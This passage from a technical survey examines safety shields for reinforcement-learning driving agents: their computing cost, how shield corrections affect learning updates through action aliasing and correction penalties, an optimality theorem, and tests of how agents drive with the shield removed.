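Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard way to keep the guarantee valid while the shield computes. The designer sets a fixed time for the calculation. The shield predicts every state the car could be in when that time is up and starts its check from those states. If the calculation overruns, the car keeps to its previous safe plan or performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

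In the motorway scene, the time allotted for computing acts like extra reaction time. At 30 m/s the car travels 12 m in 0.4 seconds, so allotting that much time raises the safe distance from 31.25 m to 43.25 m. If the shield also decides only every 0.4 seconds, the car needs another 12 m to hold its speed until the next decision takes effect, or 55.25 m in total. The actual gap is 50 m, so this shield must make the car brake, although one that computed instantly would let it hold its speed. Slow computing is still safe if the designer allows for it, but it makes the shield more conservative.

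### Tables that grow with every variable

A shield computed as a game needs a model with finitely many states. Suppose the model for the two cars in the motorway scene divides the gap into 100 steps of 1 m and each car's speed into 40 steps of 1 m/s. It then has 160,000 states. Adding a third car with its own distance and speed multiplies this number by 4,000, to 640 million.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes probabilistic shields for standard learning software. It calculates all the risks once, before training, so the shield only looks up the current state in each control cycle. The library lists every state separately, which restricts it to small models. Designers can shrink a model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the distance to the motorway exit.

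A grid-based safety value function grows in the same way. The table shows how many cells it needs with 20 or 50 values per variable and how much memory the finer grid takes at 4 bytes per cell.

| State variables | Cells, 20 values each | Cells, 50 values each | Memory for the finer grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2,500 | 10 kB |
| 3 (gap and two speeds) | 8,000 | 125,000 | 0.5 MB |
| 4 | 160,000 | 6.25 million | 25 MB |
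| 6 | 64 million | 15.6 billion | 62.5 GB |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 781 billion | 3.1 TB |

The algorithm also has to pass over the whole grid repeatedly until the values settle. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous variables. Leung and colleagues' lane-swapping table covered seven, but a seventh variable leaves room only for a coarse grid. For example, 20 values over a range of 100 m are about 5 m apart, which is a lot when two cars are driving side by side.

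Looking up a value takes little computing time by comparison. A program can estimate the value between grid points in seven dimensions by averaging the 128 surrounding cells. Leung and colleagues' controller used its table 100 times a second.

Using a neural network avoids the grid but loses the formal guarantee. Oh and colleagues needed a network because their simulated robot car supplies more than 40 observation values. They tested both evaluating the network once per decision and simulating the learned fallback until the robot stops. The simulation takes more computing but restores the guarantee. For a learned barrier function, *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) reports less than 5 ms of processor time.

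Sharing a shield among several agents also reduces the preparation needed per agent. Oh and colleagues note that one safety filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the system's behaviour and the definition of failure stay the same. New brakes or a heavier car would require a new calculation.

### Rule checks and quadratic programs

The computing time for an RSS check grows in proportion to the number of neighbouring vehicles. The following-distance formula needs about 20 arithmetic operations per vehicle, so checking 20 neighbours takes about 400. A processor performing a billion operations per second would finish these in under a microsecond, far less time than it takes to detect the vehicles.

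The time needed to solve a quadratic program depends on the number of unknowns and constraints. A barrier shield that corrects one acceleration and one steering command has two unknowns. Wang and Althoff's two-second plan has 50 unknowns in each direction, one for every time step. In a general-purpose solver, the work per iteration can grow with the cube of the number of unknowns, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints.

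*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) measured computing time for a shielded driving agent. The shield approximates the car's outline with circles, and each circle adds its own collision constraints. Computing time increased about linearly from one circle to five. With three circles, a step took less than 25 ms, including the agent's own network, so the shield could run 40 times a second. More circles fit the outline better, but the improvement levels off.

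Xu and colleagues measured a mean computing time of 3.3 ms for their shield in light traffic, rising to 8.0 ms as they added vehicles. Solving the programs took little of that time. Most went into simulating the braking manoeuvres, setting up the constraints and checking the answer, which depend only on the neighbours within reach. The computing time of a central version, which solves one program for all vehicles, grew faster than the number of vehicles. This version brought little benefit, because the mean speed with separate shields was within 1% of the mean speed with the central one for up to 20 vehicles and at most 5% lower beyond that.

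Even a small quadratic program can take too long for very fast control loops. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with an explicit formula. With one constraint, such a formula is simple. In the motorway scene with $\gamma=1$, the shield chooses the smaller of the agent's acceleration and −3 m/s². With several constraints, the formula changes from one region of states to another, so the shield has to detect when the car enters a new region.

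### Where the 473 milliseconds go

Wang and Althoff timed each part of their set-based shield on a server with an AMD EPYC 7742 processor at 2.2 GHz while the ego vehicle took random actions.

| Part of the calculation | Average time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting other traffic | 184.77 ms | 39% |
| Driving corridors along the road | 107.37 ms | 23% |
| Optimizing motion across the road | 67.67 ms | 14% |
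| Optimizing motion along the road | 43.95 ms | 9% |
| Invariably safe set | 42.53 ms | 9% |
| Driving corridors across the road | 4.10 ms | 1% |
| Remainder | 22.86 ms | 5% |
| Total | 473.25 ms | 100% |

The agent makes a new plan every 400 ms, so the prototype as measured was too slow to drive in real time, although Wang and Althoff describe its guarantees as real-time. They expect it to run faster without the Python interfaces, using only the C++ core. Cutting the runtime by just over 15% would bring the average below 400 ms, but individual cycles could still run late. Each late cycle forces the car to continue along its stored fail-safe trajectory, which is safe but may make the car brake only because the computation was late.

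Dense traffic makes late cycles more likely because the time for the set-based prediction grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. It also grows in proportion to the number of time intervals, so if the planning horizon rose from two seconds to four, the prediction alone would take about 370 ms. The safe set leaves out swerving. Including a two-second swerve would require predicting the traffic for another two seconds, which would add roughly 185 ms per cycle.

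Wang and Althoff shortened the computation by replacing the curved edge of the safe set with a straight line. This step takes 2.17 ms, whereas a general method for finding convex regions took 185.59 ms and kept slightly less of the set. With the general method, the whole cycle would have taken about 657 ms.

Checking the agent's plan before looking for a better one could also reduce computing time. If the plan is already safe, the shield needs neither corridors nor optimization, which together take almost half the time. This would shorten training with a competent agent, but it wouldn't help in cycles where the agent proposes a dangerous plan and the shield has to correct it before the deadline.

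### What Kochdumper's 43 milliseconds measure

Kochdumper and colleagues report 0.043 seconds for their driving shield, or 0.035 seconds when they merge similar constraints. These times cover only the search for the nearest safe action. They exclude predicting the other vehicles and computing 60 reachable sets, which was done in advance. Wang and Althoff's shield takes about ten times as long in total, but its corresponding optimization steps take 0.112 seconds. Even these figures are hard to compare, because Kochdumper and colleagues used a 2.9 GHz quad-core i7 processor and planned only 0.8 seconds ahead.

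Computing the reachable sets during the drive would take a lot of computing time, because the work grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables. Doubling the variables multiplies the work by 32. If the sets are prepared in advance, the preparation work grows exponentially with the number of variables, since each set covers only a small range of starting states. Cars need fewer stored sets because a car moves in the same way wherever it is and whichever direction it faces, so the program can shift and rotate a stored set to fit. In a four-variable car model, this leaves only the speed to divide into ranges.

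The search for the nearest action can also become slow. Its binary variables represent which side of an obstacle to pass, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with their number for all known algorithms. Without them, the problem is much easier. For a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a convex region, the search took only 4 ms. On the small racing car, with its 1.9 GHz ARM processor, it took 140 ms. The car started a new calculation as soon as the last one finished. This was fast enough at its top speed of 0.5 m/s, where it moves 7 cm in 140 ms, but a car at 30 m/s would move 4.2 m in that time.

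### Shields that fit in a few lines of code

Shields that run on small embedded computers must require very little computation. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a program that writes such shields automatically. Aegis first builds a fallback controller whose command is a weighted sum of the state variables. The shield replaces the agent's command with the fallback's if the two differ by more than a fixed threshold.

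In one example, a quadcopter has tilt angle $\eta$ and turning rate $\omega$, the fallback command is $-0.48\eta-1.29\omega$, and the threshold is 0.59. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\omega=0$, the fallback command is −0.24, so the shield accepts a command of 0.3 from the agent but replaces one of 0.5. An earlier method, VRL, predicts the next state and evaluates a fourth-degree polynomial to decide whether that state is safe. Such a polynomial has up to 15 terms with two state variables and up to 330 with seven, as in Shi and colleagues' simulation of four cars driving in a line.

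They compared the methods on eight control tasks, using a server with an Intel Xeon E5-2698 processor.

| Average over eight tasks | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build the shield | 337 s | 112 s |
| Running time added by the shield | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |

The added running time is the total for a run of the system, not the time per decision, so it shows only that Aegis is about twice as fast as the other shield. In two of the tasks, a simulated self-driving car travels at constant speed and only has to stay near the middle of its lane. Neither shield has to predict what other drivers will do, which takes the most computing time in Wang and Althoff's system.

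Both methods prevented every safety violation in 1,000 runs per task. However, Aegis verifies only that the fallback is safe when it controls the system alone. This doesn't prove that the system is safe when an agent's commands stay just below the threshold at every step. Aegis chooses the threshold by running simulations and counting violations and unnecessary interventions. With random thresholds, the shields allowed an average of 117 violations per 1,000 runs.

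### What engineers have to supply

The engineering effort depends largely on how much of a shield can be reused in other traffic situations. The RSS formulas are quick to program but, like Wang's barrier functions, they cover only the situations they were derived for.

Shield synthesis automates the derivation, but an engineer still has to model the environment in a specialized language, decide which details affect safety, and write a function that matches the agent's observations to the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer regard this work as the main remaining obstacle. Their software generates models automatically for some small grid worlds, but a traffic model would still require manual work.

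Set-based shields need a lane map and more software at the start, including programs for prediction, reachable sets and optimization. The same programs can then handle different road layouts without a new proof for each. Engineers still have to check the vehicle model against recorded drives and choose a planning horizon and a replanning interval. A longer horizon usually gives the agent more freedom to act but takes longer to compute.

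### Ten million training steps

Even a short computing time per step adds up during training. The table converts each published time into the distance a car covers at 30 m/s in that time and the total computing time for ten million sequential decisions. The published times come from different computers and cover different parts of the work, so they show orders of magnitude but can't be used to rank the methods.

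| Shield | Time per decision | Distance at 30 m/s | Ten million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, complete shield | 3.3–8.0 ms | 0.1–0.24 m | 9–22 hours |
| *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learned filter | under 5 ms | under 0.15 m | under 14 hours |
| *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, shield and agent | under 25 ms | under 0.75 m | under 2.9 days |
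| Kochdumper and colleagues, projection only | 43 ms | 1.3 m | 5 days |
| Wang and Althoff, complete shield | 473 ms | 14.2 m | 55 days |

Wang and Althoff's learning curves extend to about 15 million steps. If every step required a new plan, the shield would need 82 days of computing. If these are the simulator's 0.04-second steps, the shield runs only once every ten steps and needs about eight days. Running 64 simulators in parallel, each on its own processor core, would shorten even the 82 days to about 31 hours, although the total amount of computing would stay the same. A shield may also reduce the number of steps the agent needs, which would offset part of the added computing.

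According to Wang and Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues added their driving shield only after training because it was slow. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which suit many kinds of system but are less efficient for cars. Kochdumper and colleagues did, however, train a quadrotor agent with the shield active. Each search took 4 ms and the agent converged after 400,000 steps, so even a search at every step would have added only about 27 minutes.

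Leaving the shield out of training is acceptable when all the crashes happen in a simulator. But the agent then trains without having its actions corrected, and may keep proposing manoeuvres that the shield will reject on the road.

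## How a shield's corrections enter the learning update

An agent that trains behind a shield often receives a reward for an action it did not propose. Suppose the agent in the motorway scene proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s², but a barrier shield with $\gamma=1.6$ limits acceleration to at most 0. The car holds its speed, and the environment returns a reward. The designer must decide whether the learning algorithm should attribute that reward to the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² or the executed acceleration of 0.

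### Four ways to record a corrected action

A learning algorithm stores each step as the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The next state is always the one the car actually reached. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options for the action and the reward. The table shows each option for the example, with invented values of 5 for the reward and 4 for the penalty.

| Option | Their name for it | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
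|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | naive | +2 | 5 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | adaption penalty | +2 | 1 |
| Executed action | safe action | 0 | 5 |
| Both, as two records | both | +2 and 0 | 1 and 5 |

If the shield lets the action through, all four options produce the same record. When the shield corrected an action, Alshiekh and colleagues recorded the executed action, Shao and colleagues recorded the proposed one, and Kochdumper and colleagues added a penalty.

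PPO is an *on-policy* method, meaning it learns only from experience collected with the latest version of the policy. Each update raises or lowers the probability of the recorded actions, so PPO needs the actions the policy actually drew. Suppose the policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 2 m/s² and standard deviation 0.5 m/s², and PPO records the shield's correction, 0, instead of the draw. Under that policy, 0 is extremely unlikely, and moving the mean by only 0.023 m/s² changes the probability density at 0 by 20%, the usual limit for one update. If the reward was lower than expected, the update makes 0 less likely, which pushes the mean further into the unsafe range.

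An *off-policy* method keeps old experience in a buffer and can learn from actions that another policy chose. Many such methods learn Q-values, so a record that holding speed earned 5 is useful regardless of which policy chose that action. But if the buffer contains only executed actions, it has no unsafe ones, and the network's Q-value for an unsafe acceleration such as +2 is a guess. If the Q-values rise as acceleration approaches 0 from below, the network may extrapolate that rise, and the agent will keep proposing more acceleration. Recording both the proposed and executed actions adds penalized examples of unsafe proposals to the buffer.

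### When every proposal has the same result

Recording the proposed action creates a different problem. With mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the policy draws a value below 0 only about once in 32,000 times, and the shield changes all other draws to 0. In 2,000 draws from this state, there is a 94% chance that the car takes the same action every time. The returns then give no indication of which way to move the mean.

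The policy gradient for the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[A\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right],$$

where $u$ is the proposed action and $A$ is its *advantage*, the amount by which its return exceeds the expected return. If $A$ is the same for all draws, those above the mean cancel those below it. Suppose the best acceleration in this state is −1 m/s² and the return from accelerating at $a$ is $-(a+1)^2$. Without a shield, the gradient at a mean of 2 is −6, a strong push towards less acceleration. With the shield, it is about −0.00006.

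In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term *action aliasing* for cases where several proposed actions lead to the same executed action and therefore earn the same return. Many algorithms guide the policy with a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of states or actions. A perfect critic of actions would assign the same value to all the aliased proposals. Markgraf and colleagues note that an imperfect critic can sometimes do better, because its errors may leave a gradient for the policy to follow.

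When the agent controls several actions at once, projection removes only part of the gradient. It maps all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe region to the same point on the edge, so the agent can't learn how far outside the region its proposal was. The agent can still learn to move along the edge. At a corner, projection maps a wedge of proposals to one point, and the gradient disappears in both directions.

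Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated quadrotor held in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions and then improved a policy with 50 gradient steps. Without a shield, the policy reached the best action, which happened to be safe. With a shield that projected its actions, the policy never proposed a safe action, and the projected action that was executed was not the best safe one.

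### What a penalty restores

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u-\tilde u\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\tilde u$ is the executed action and $w$ is a weight. In the example with $w=1$, the penalty alone contributes −4 to the gradient at a mean of 2, so the mean moves towards the safe range. When it reaches 0, half of the draws are safe. The original reward then contributes −0.6 and the penalty −0.4, and the policy can continue towards −1.

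Deducting a fixed amount for every correction helps much less here, because proposals of 1.5 and 2.5 lose the same number of points. With a deduction of 1 point, the gradient at a mean of 2 is only about −0.0003. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents trained with proportional penalties have often outperformed agents trained with constant penalties or none, and that Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in experiments with real quadrotors. A fixed deduction can be enough once the agent proposes safe actions fairly often, because it can then compare proposals that lose points with proposals that don't.

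A penalty also changes the agent's goal. Suppose each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration earns one point, holding speed is the best action the shield allows, and the agent draws its actions with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². With $w=1$, the best mean acceleration is just above 0. With $w=10$, it is about −0.5 m/s², so the agent brakes slightly on average to avoid corrections, although it could safely hold its speed.

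### Masking and replacement

Masking a list of manoeuvres avoids aliasing because the agent chooses only among the permitted ones, so the action it proposes is always the action executed and recorded. Q-learning must also apply the mask in the next state, because it estimates an action's value from the reward plus the discounted value of the best action there. If keeping the lane is worth 4 in that state, braking 3 and a forbidden lane change 9, the algorithm should use 4. Otherwise the agent would seek out states for a manoeuvre that the mask removes.

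Krasowski and colleagues' mask for continuous actions rescales the agent's full action range to a smaller box of safe actions. Different proposals still produce different actions, so the gradient does not vanish. With this mask, the algorithm should record the agent's proposal, because the same proposal maps to different accelerations as the box changes from state to state.

Replacement loses more of the gradient than projection does. In a given state, a fail-safe controller supplies the same action for every unsafe proposal, so the reward doesn't change in any direction within the unsafe range. If the shield draws a random safe action instead, the results vary, but they don't depend on the agent's proposal, so the expected return is still constant across that range.

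Random replacement gives the agent more varied experience than projection, because random draws cover the whole safe region while projection repeatedly executes actions at its edge.

### Projection as a layer of the policy

So far, the shield has been part of the environment, and the algorithm has had to discover its effects from data. *Differentiable projection* makes the shield the last layer of the policy network instead. The critic then judges only executed actions. To update the network's weights $\theta$, the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal $u$ would change the executed action $\tilde u$:

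$$\frac{\partial \tilde u}{\partial\theta}=M\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial\theta},\qquad M=\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}.$$

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) derived the factor $M$ for deterministic policies. They showed that the policy gradient is generally biased if the critic evaluates executed actions and the algorithm omits $M$. When the shield projects onto a straight edge with unit normal $n$, $M=I-nn^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

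Suppose the edge runs at 45 degrees, with $n=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the critic's slope is 1 for the first action and 3 for the second. Multiplying $(1,3)$ by $M$ removes $(2,2)$, the part perpendicular to the edge, and leaves $(-1,1)$. The policy therefore learns to use less of the first action and more of the second, which moves it along the edge.

In the example with a single acceleration, $M$ is zero for every unsafe proposal, so differentiable projection doesn't remove aliasing. The gradient disappears in the projection layer instead of the critic, and an inaccurate critic can no longer provide a useful one. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more damage with differentiable projection than with the shield in the environment.

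Researchers have added a term to the policy's training objective that penalizes the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Markgraf and colleagues suggest a second critic that also learns the penalties likely to follow in later steps. Across a range of tasks, differentiable projection matched or outperformed the version that treats projection as part of the environment when both had similar improvements. However, it requires changing the learning algorithm, and computing the additional derivatives slows every update.

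For some algorithms, both designs produce the same updates. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO that draws its actions at random and has a critic that estimates the value of states only. Their proof does not cover PPO.

According to Gros and colleagues, an algorithm that draws actions randomly should use the probability of the *proposed* action and the advantage of the *executed* one. It needs the proposed action's probability because almost all of the policy's probability may fall on a single executed action, such as 0 in the example, which then has no ordinary probability density to differentiate. An on-policy method follows this rule when it records the proposed action and the reward from the executed one. The resulting gradient is unbiased but can still be almost zero.

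### A pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They ran five algorithms with ten random seeds each: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, a deep Q-network, and two off-policy methods for continuous actions, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. All the shields used the same controlled invariant set. In the main comparison, the replacement method substituted random safe actions for unsafe ones.

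No shielded agent violated the safety limits, whereas the unshielded agents violated them during training, even after their performance had levelled off. The table shows the reward on the quadrotor task, averaged over the five algorithms.

| Recorded | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | better than projection or masking | much worse than replacement |
| Proposed action with a penalty | best of the four options | best of the four options |
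| Executed action | worse than recording the proposal | better than recording the proposal |
| Both | worse than recording the proposal | better than recording the proposal |

The agents trained with a penalty needed the fewest corrections and earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Even a constant penalty improved the results.

Krasowski and colleagues suspect that recording the executed action worsened results with action replacement because the substitute action is usually further from the proposed one, and so less likely under the current policy. The effect was especially clear with PPO. They recommend using a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy methods.

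Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe region, which often left few safe actions for the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent had hardly any choice. Small numerical errors also made the projection's optimization problem infeasible. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the edge, with a margin that the system could learn.

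These tasks favour penalties because the agent gets the most reward by staying near a resting position that is also safe. A driving agent rewarded for arriving early has an incentive to stay near the edge of the safe set, where random exploration triggers more corrections and a large penalty would make it drive more slowly. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that in other environments a penalty may need careful tuning or fail.

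### Why the best safe policy remains available

Aliasing can make good behaviour hard to find, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al.) proves this for a perfect shield, which always returns an action that keeps the system in the largest controlled invariant set and never changes an action that already does so.

The theorem has three parts. Every training run that starts in the protected set stays safe. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the shielded one, under its usual conditions. And a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the shielded environment is also, as long as it acts through the same shield, within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy could achieve.

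The proof compares two equations for the best achievable return. Let $F(s,a)$ be the action the shield executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. In the shielded environment, the agent may propose anything:

$$V_{\text{shield}}(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\big\{r(s,F(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_{\text{shield}}(s')]\big\}.$$

An ideal planner without a shield would have to restrict itself to safe actions:

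$$V_{\text{safe}}(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_{\text{safe}}(s')]\big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. The shield leaves each safe action unchanged and never executes an unsafe one, so the values of $F(s,a)$ over all possible proposals $a$ are exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. Some options occur several times in the first equation, but this doesn't change the maximum.

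Applying the right-hand side of either equation to two guesses for $V$ reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Each equation therefore has only one solution, and because their right-hand sides are the same, the two equations have the same solution. A policy that acts through the shield earns the same reward in the real environment as in the shielded one, because it executes the same actions in both.

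The argument holds for projection and for replacement with a fixed fallback action. It also holds for replacement with a random safe action, since an average over safe actions can't be better than the best of them.

The theorem does not guarantee that a particular agent will find the best policy in a reasonable time. The usual conditions for convergence include enough exploration, but a policy that almost always proposes about +2 explores only one executed action. Convergence proofs exist for tabular Q-learning, for example, but usually not for methods that use large neural networks.

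### Testing the premises

Most practical shields protect a smaller set than the largest possible one. The same argument then shows that the agent can reach the best return among the policies its shield permits, which may be much lower than the best safe return. Suppose a shield never approves overtaking, and the leading vehicle in the motorway scene stays at 20 m/s for 3 km. The ego vehicle then needs about 150 seconds instead of 100, and training cannot remove the delay. A barrier shield also does not meet the definition, since it rejects some safe actions only for shrinking the margin too fast.

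The theorem also requires the shield to respond the same way throughout training. If a shield gets better measurements of the brakes, it may start changing a proposal of +2 m/s² to +1 instead of 0. An off-policy algorithm that recorded proposals then has outdated examples in its buffer. Records of executed actions remain valid, because the effect of accelerating at 1 m/s² does not depend on the shield.

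Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) describe such a shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. It starts with a small safe set and repeatedly recalculates the set and its permitted actions from the data the agent collects. They prove how reliable one such calculation is for a set chosen in advance, but acknowledge that repeated updates from the same data need a further proof. The shield therefore does not yet have a complete safety guarantee, and it also lacks the fixed behaviour that the theorem requires.

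A shield with a fixed program can still respond differently to the same traffic situation. Wang and Althoff's shield follows its stored fail-safe trajectory when it finds no new one, so the executed action depends partly on an earlier plan. Including the stored plan in the agent's observation would remove this source of variation, but the agent would have to learn from a larger state.

Removing the shield after training violates the theorem's last premise. In a state where 0 is the best safe acceleration, proposals of 0, +2 and +4 all earn the same reward while the shield is active, so all three count as optimal. Without the shield, the car would carry out whichever one the agent had learned. A penalty makes the safe proposal preferable but doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose it.

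### Two shields in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small robot car with two driven wheels had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In another, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the walls. The researchers trained SAC agents with five random seeds per method.

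The two shields from the section on computing time used the same learned safety policy as their fallback. The *value-based* shield used a network's estimate, while the *rollout-based* one simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback and required the robot to nearly stop without a violation. For comparison, Oh and colleagues trained an unshielded SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. They also trained an agent with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost of violations below a limit.

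| Method | Violations while learning the task | Return, goal task | Return, circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based shield | none | equal to unshielded SAC | highest |
| Value-based shield | some, but fewer than without a shield | equal to unshielded SAC | similar to unshielded SAC |
| Unshielded SAC | many | equal to both shields | below the rollout-based shield |
| CPO | many | lower at first, eventually equal | below the rollout-based shield |

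On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based shield also learned substantially faster than the others. Driving fast along the circle often leads an inexperienced agent into the walls, and the shield prevented those crashes. The advantage was smaller on the goal task, where the direct route is often free of obstacles.

The violation counts leave out the preparation of the shields. The safety policy trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. For the value-based shield, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept those with high returns and few violations, so a threshold chosen without this tuning might have done worse. The obstacles also never moved, which made stopping a safe fallback, unlike in traffic.

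The returns support the claim that a good shield need not reduce performance. They don't show how close the agents came to the best safe policy, because nobody knows that policy's return in these tasks. Neither shield met the theorem's definition of a perfect shield, since both relied on a learned fallback.

### The earlier case against projection

Oh and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues among researchers who see hard safety limits as an obstacle to learning. The two papers are compatible because they assign Q-values to different things. Gros and colleagues consider an agent whose Q-values describe executed actions and are reliable only for safe ones. The agent ignores the limits and picks the action with the best Q-value, then the shield replaces that action with the nearest safe one, which may not be the best safe action.

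In the braking and steering example from the section on control barrier shields, ordinary projection corrects each by 2. If steering changes are weighted three times as heavily, the penalty for this correction is $2^2+3\cdot2^2=16$, whereas correcting the braking by 3 and the steering by 1 gives a penalty of only $3^2+3\cdot1^2=12$. Gros and colleagues avoid the loss from projection by directly searching the safe actions for the one with the best Q-value, but they did not investigate how large this loss is in practice.

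In Oh and colleagues' shielded environment, the Q-value of a proposal includes the effect of the correction. If the best safe correction is the action (3, 1), the agent can propose that action itself, and the shield will not change it. Adding a shield only after training removes this opportunity, because the agent never learns how the shield changes its unsafe proposals.

Oh and colleagues cite Bejarano and colleagues for evidence that an agent that doesn't know about its shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, which leads to chattering. They also cite them for evidence that agents trained with the shield in place avoid violations and learn their task faster.

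## What driving agents learned behind each kind of shield

Switching a shield off after training shows how much of the safe driving came from the agent itself. This *removal test* is useful even though the shield would stay on in real traffic, because an agent that drives badly on its own needs constant correction and is likely to drive unsafely if the shield fails.

### Wang's removal test

Wang trained three PPO agents on highD scenarios. One had no shield, one drove behind the barrier shield described earlier, and one drove behind the same shield and also lost points each time the shield corrected it. All three set the car's turning rate and acceleration directly. They earned 1,000 points for reaching the goal and 5 points for every metre of progress towards it. They lost 1,000 points for colliding or leaving the road, and 200 for running out of time.

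Wang then tested the best model from each training run on about 900 other scenarios. The table also includes an earlier agent that Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained to choose lane changes behind a set-based mask.

| Training | Shield in the test | Collisions | Left the road | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | off | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| Barrier shield | on | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
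| Barrier shield | off | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| Barrier shield with penalty | on | 0% | 0% | 88.11% |
| Barrier shield with penalty | off | 4.33% | 0.34% | 89.95% |
| Set-based mask | on | 0% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Set-based mask | off | 23% | 0% | 60.7% |

(Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's own paper gives the masked agent a goal rate of 87.5% with the shield on, so Wang may have swapped two digits.)

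With the shield on, both barrier-shielded agents had no accidents and reached the goal more often than the unshielded agent. For the shielded agent without a penalty, less than half of the 10-point gain came from avoiding accidents, and the rest came from running out of time in about 7% of scenarios instead of 13%. Wang suggests that this agent learned to reach the goal more easily because it did not also have to learn safety.

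With the shield off, the same agent crashed or left the road in 48% of scenarios, compared with under 4% for the agent that had never had a shield. The penalty reduced the 48% to less than 5%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The penalized agent still had more collisions than the unshielded one, about 39 against 28, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Wang tested only one model per method, so the results don't show how much the numbers would vary if the training were repeated.

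### Why the agent came to depend on its shield

Behind the shield, the agent never receives the 1,000-point crash penalty. Without a penalty for corrections, it does not learn to prefer proposing mildly unsafe actions over extremely unsafe ones, because of the vanishing gradient described in the previous section.

The agent also lacks experience of danger, so its first unsafe action without the shield can take the car into a state that rarely or never occurred in training, such as a gap far below the safe distance. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff give this explanation for their masked agent, which had never faced dangerous situations and their high penalties.

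Wang's penalty makes unsafe proposals cost something even though the shield corrects them:

$$r_{\text{safe}}=-50\,\frac{|u_1-u_{1,\text{RL}}|}{\dot\psi_{\max}}-50\,\frac{|u_2-u_{2,\text{RL}}|}{a_{\max}} .$$

Here $u_1$ is the executed turning rate and $u_2$ the executed acceleration, and the subscript RL marks the agent's proposals. The denominators are the largest possible turning rate and acceleration.

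If $a_{\max}$ is 8 m/s² and the shield requires braking at 3 m/s², the agent loses 18.75 points each time it proposes to hold its speed and 43.75 each time it proposes to accelerate at 4 m/s². It acts 25 times a second, so if it keeps proposing to hold its speed for a little over two seconds, it loses as many points as it would for a crash. During training, the penalized agent needed much smaller corrections than the other shielded agent and reached its goals equally often.

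### The same agents in traffic that reacts

Wang also tested the agents in SUMO, where other cars respond to the ego vehicle. The last column can be calculated from the others, because every run that didn't end in another way timed out.

| Training | Shield in the test | Collisions | Left the road | Goals reached | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | off | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.01% | 11.1% |
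| Barrier shield | on | 0% | 0% | 68.78% | 31.2% |
| Barrier shield | off | 4.49% | 34.16% | 35.33% | 26.0% |
| Barrier shield with penalty | on | 0% | 0% | 82.42% | 17.6% |
| Barrier shield with penalty | off | 0.77% | 0.07% | 81.75% | 17.4% |

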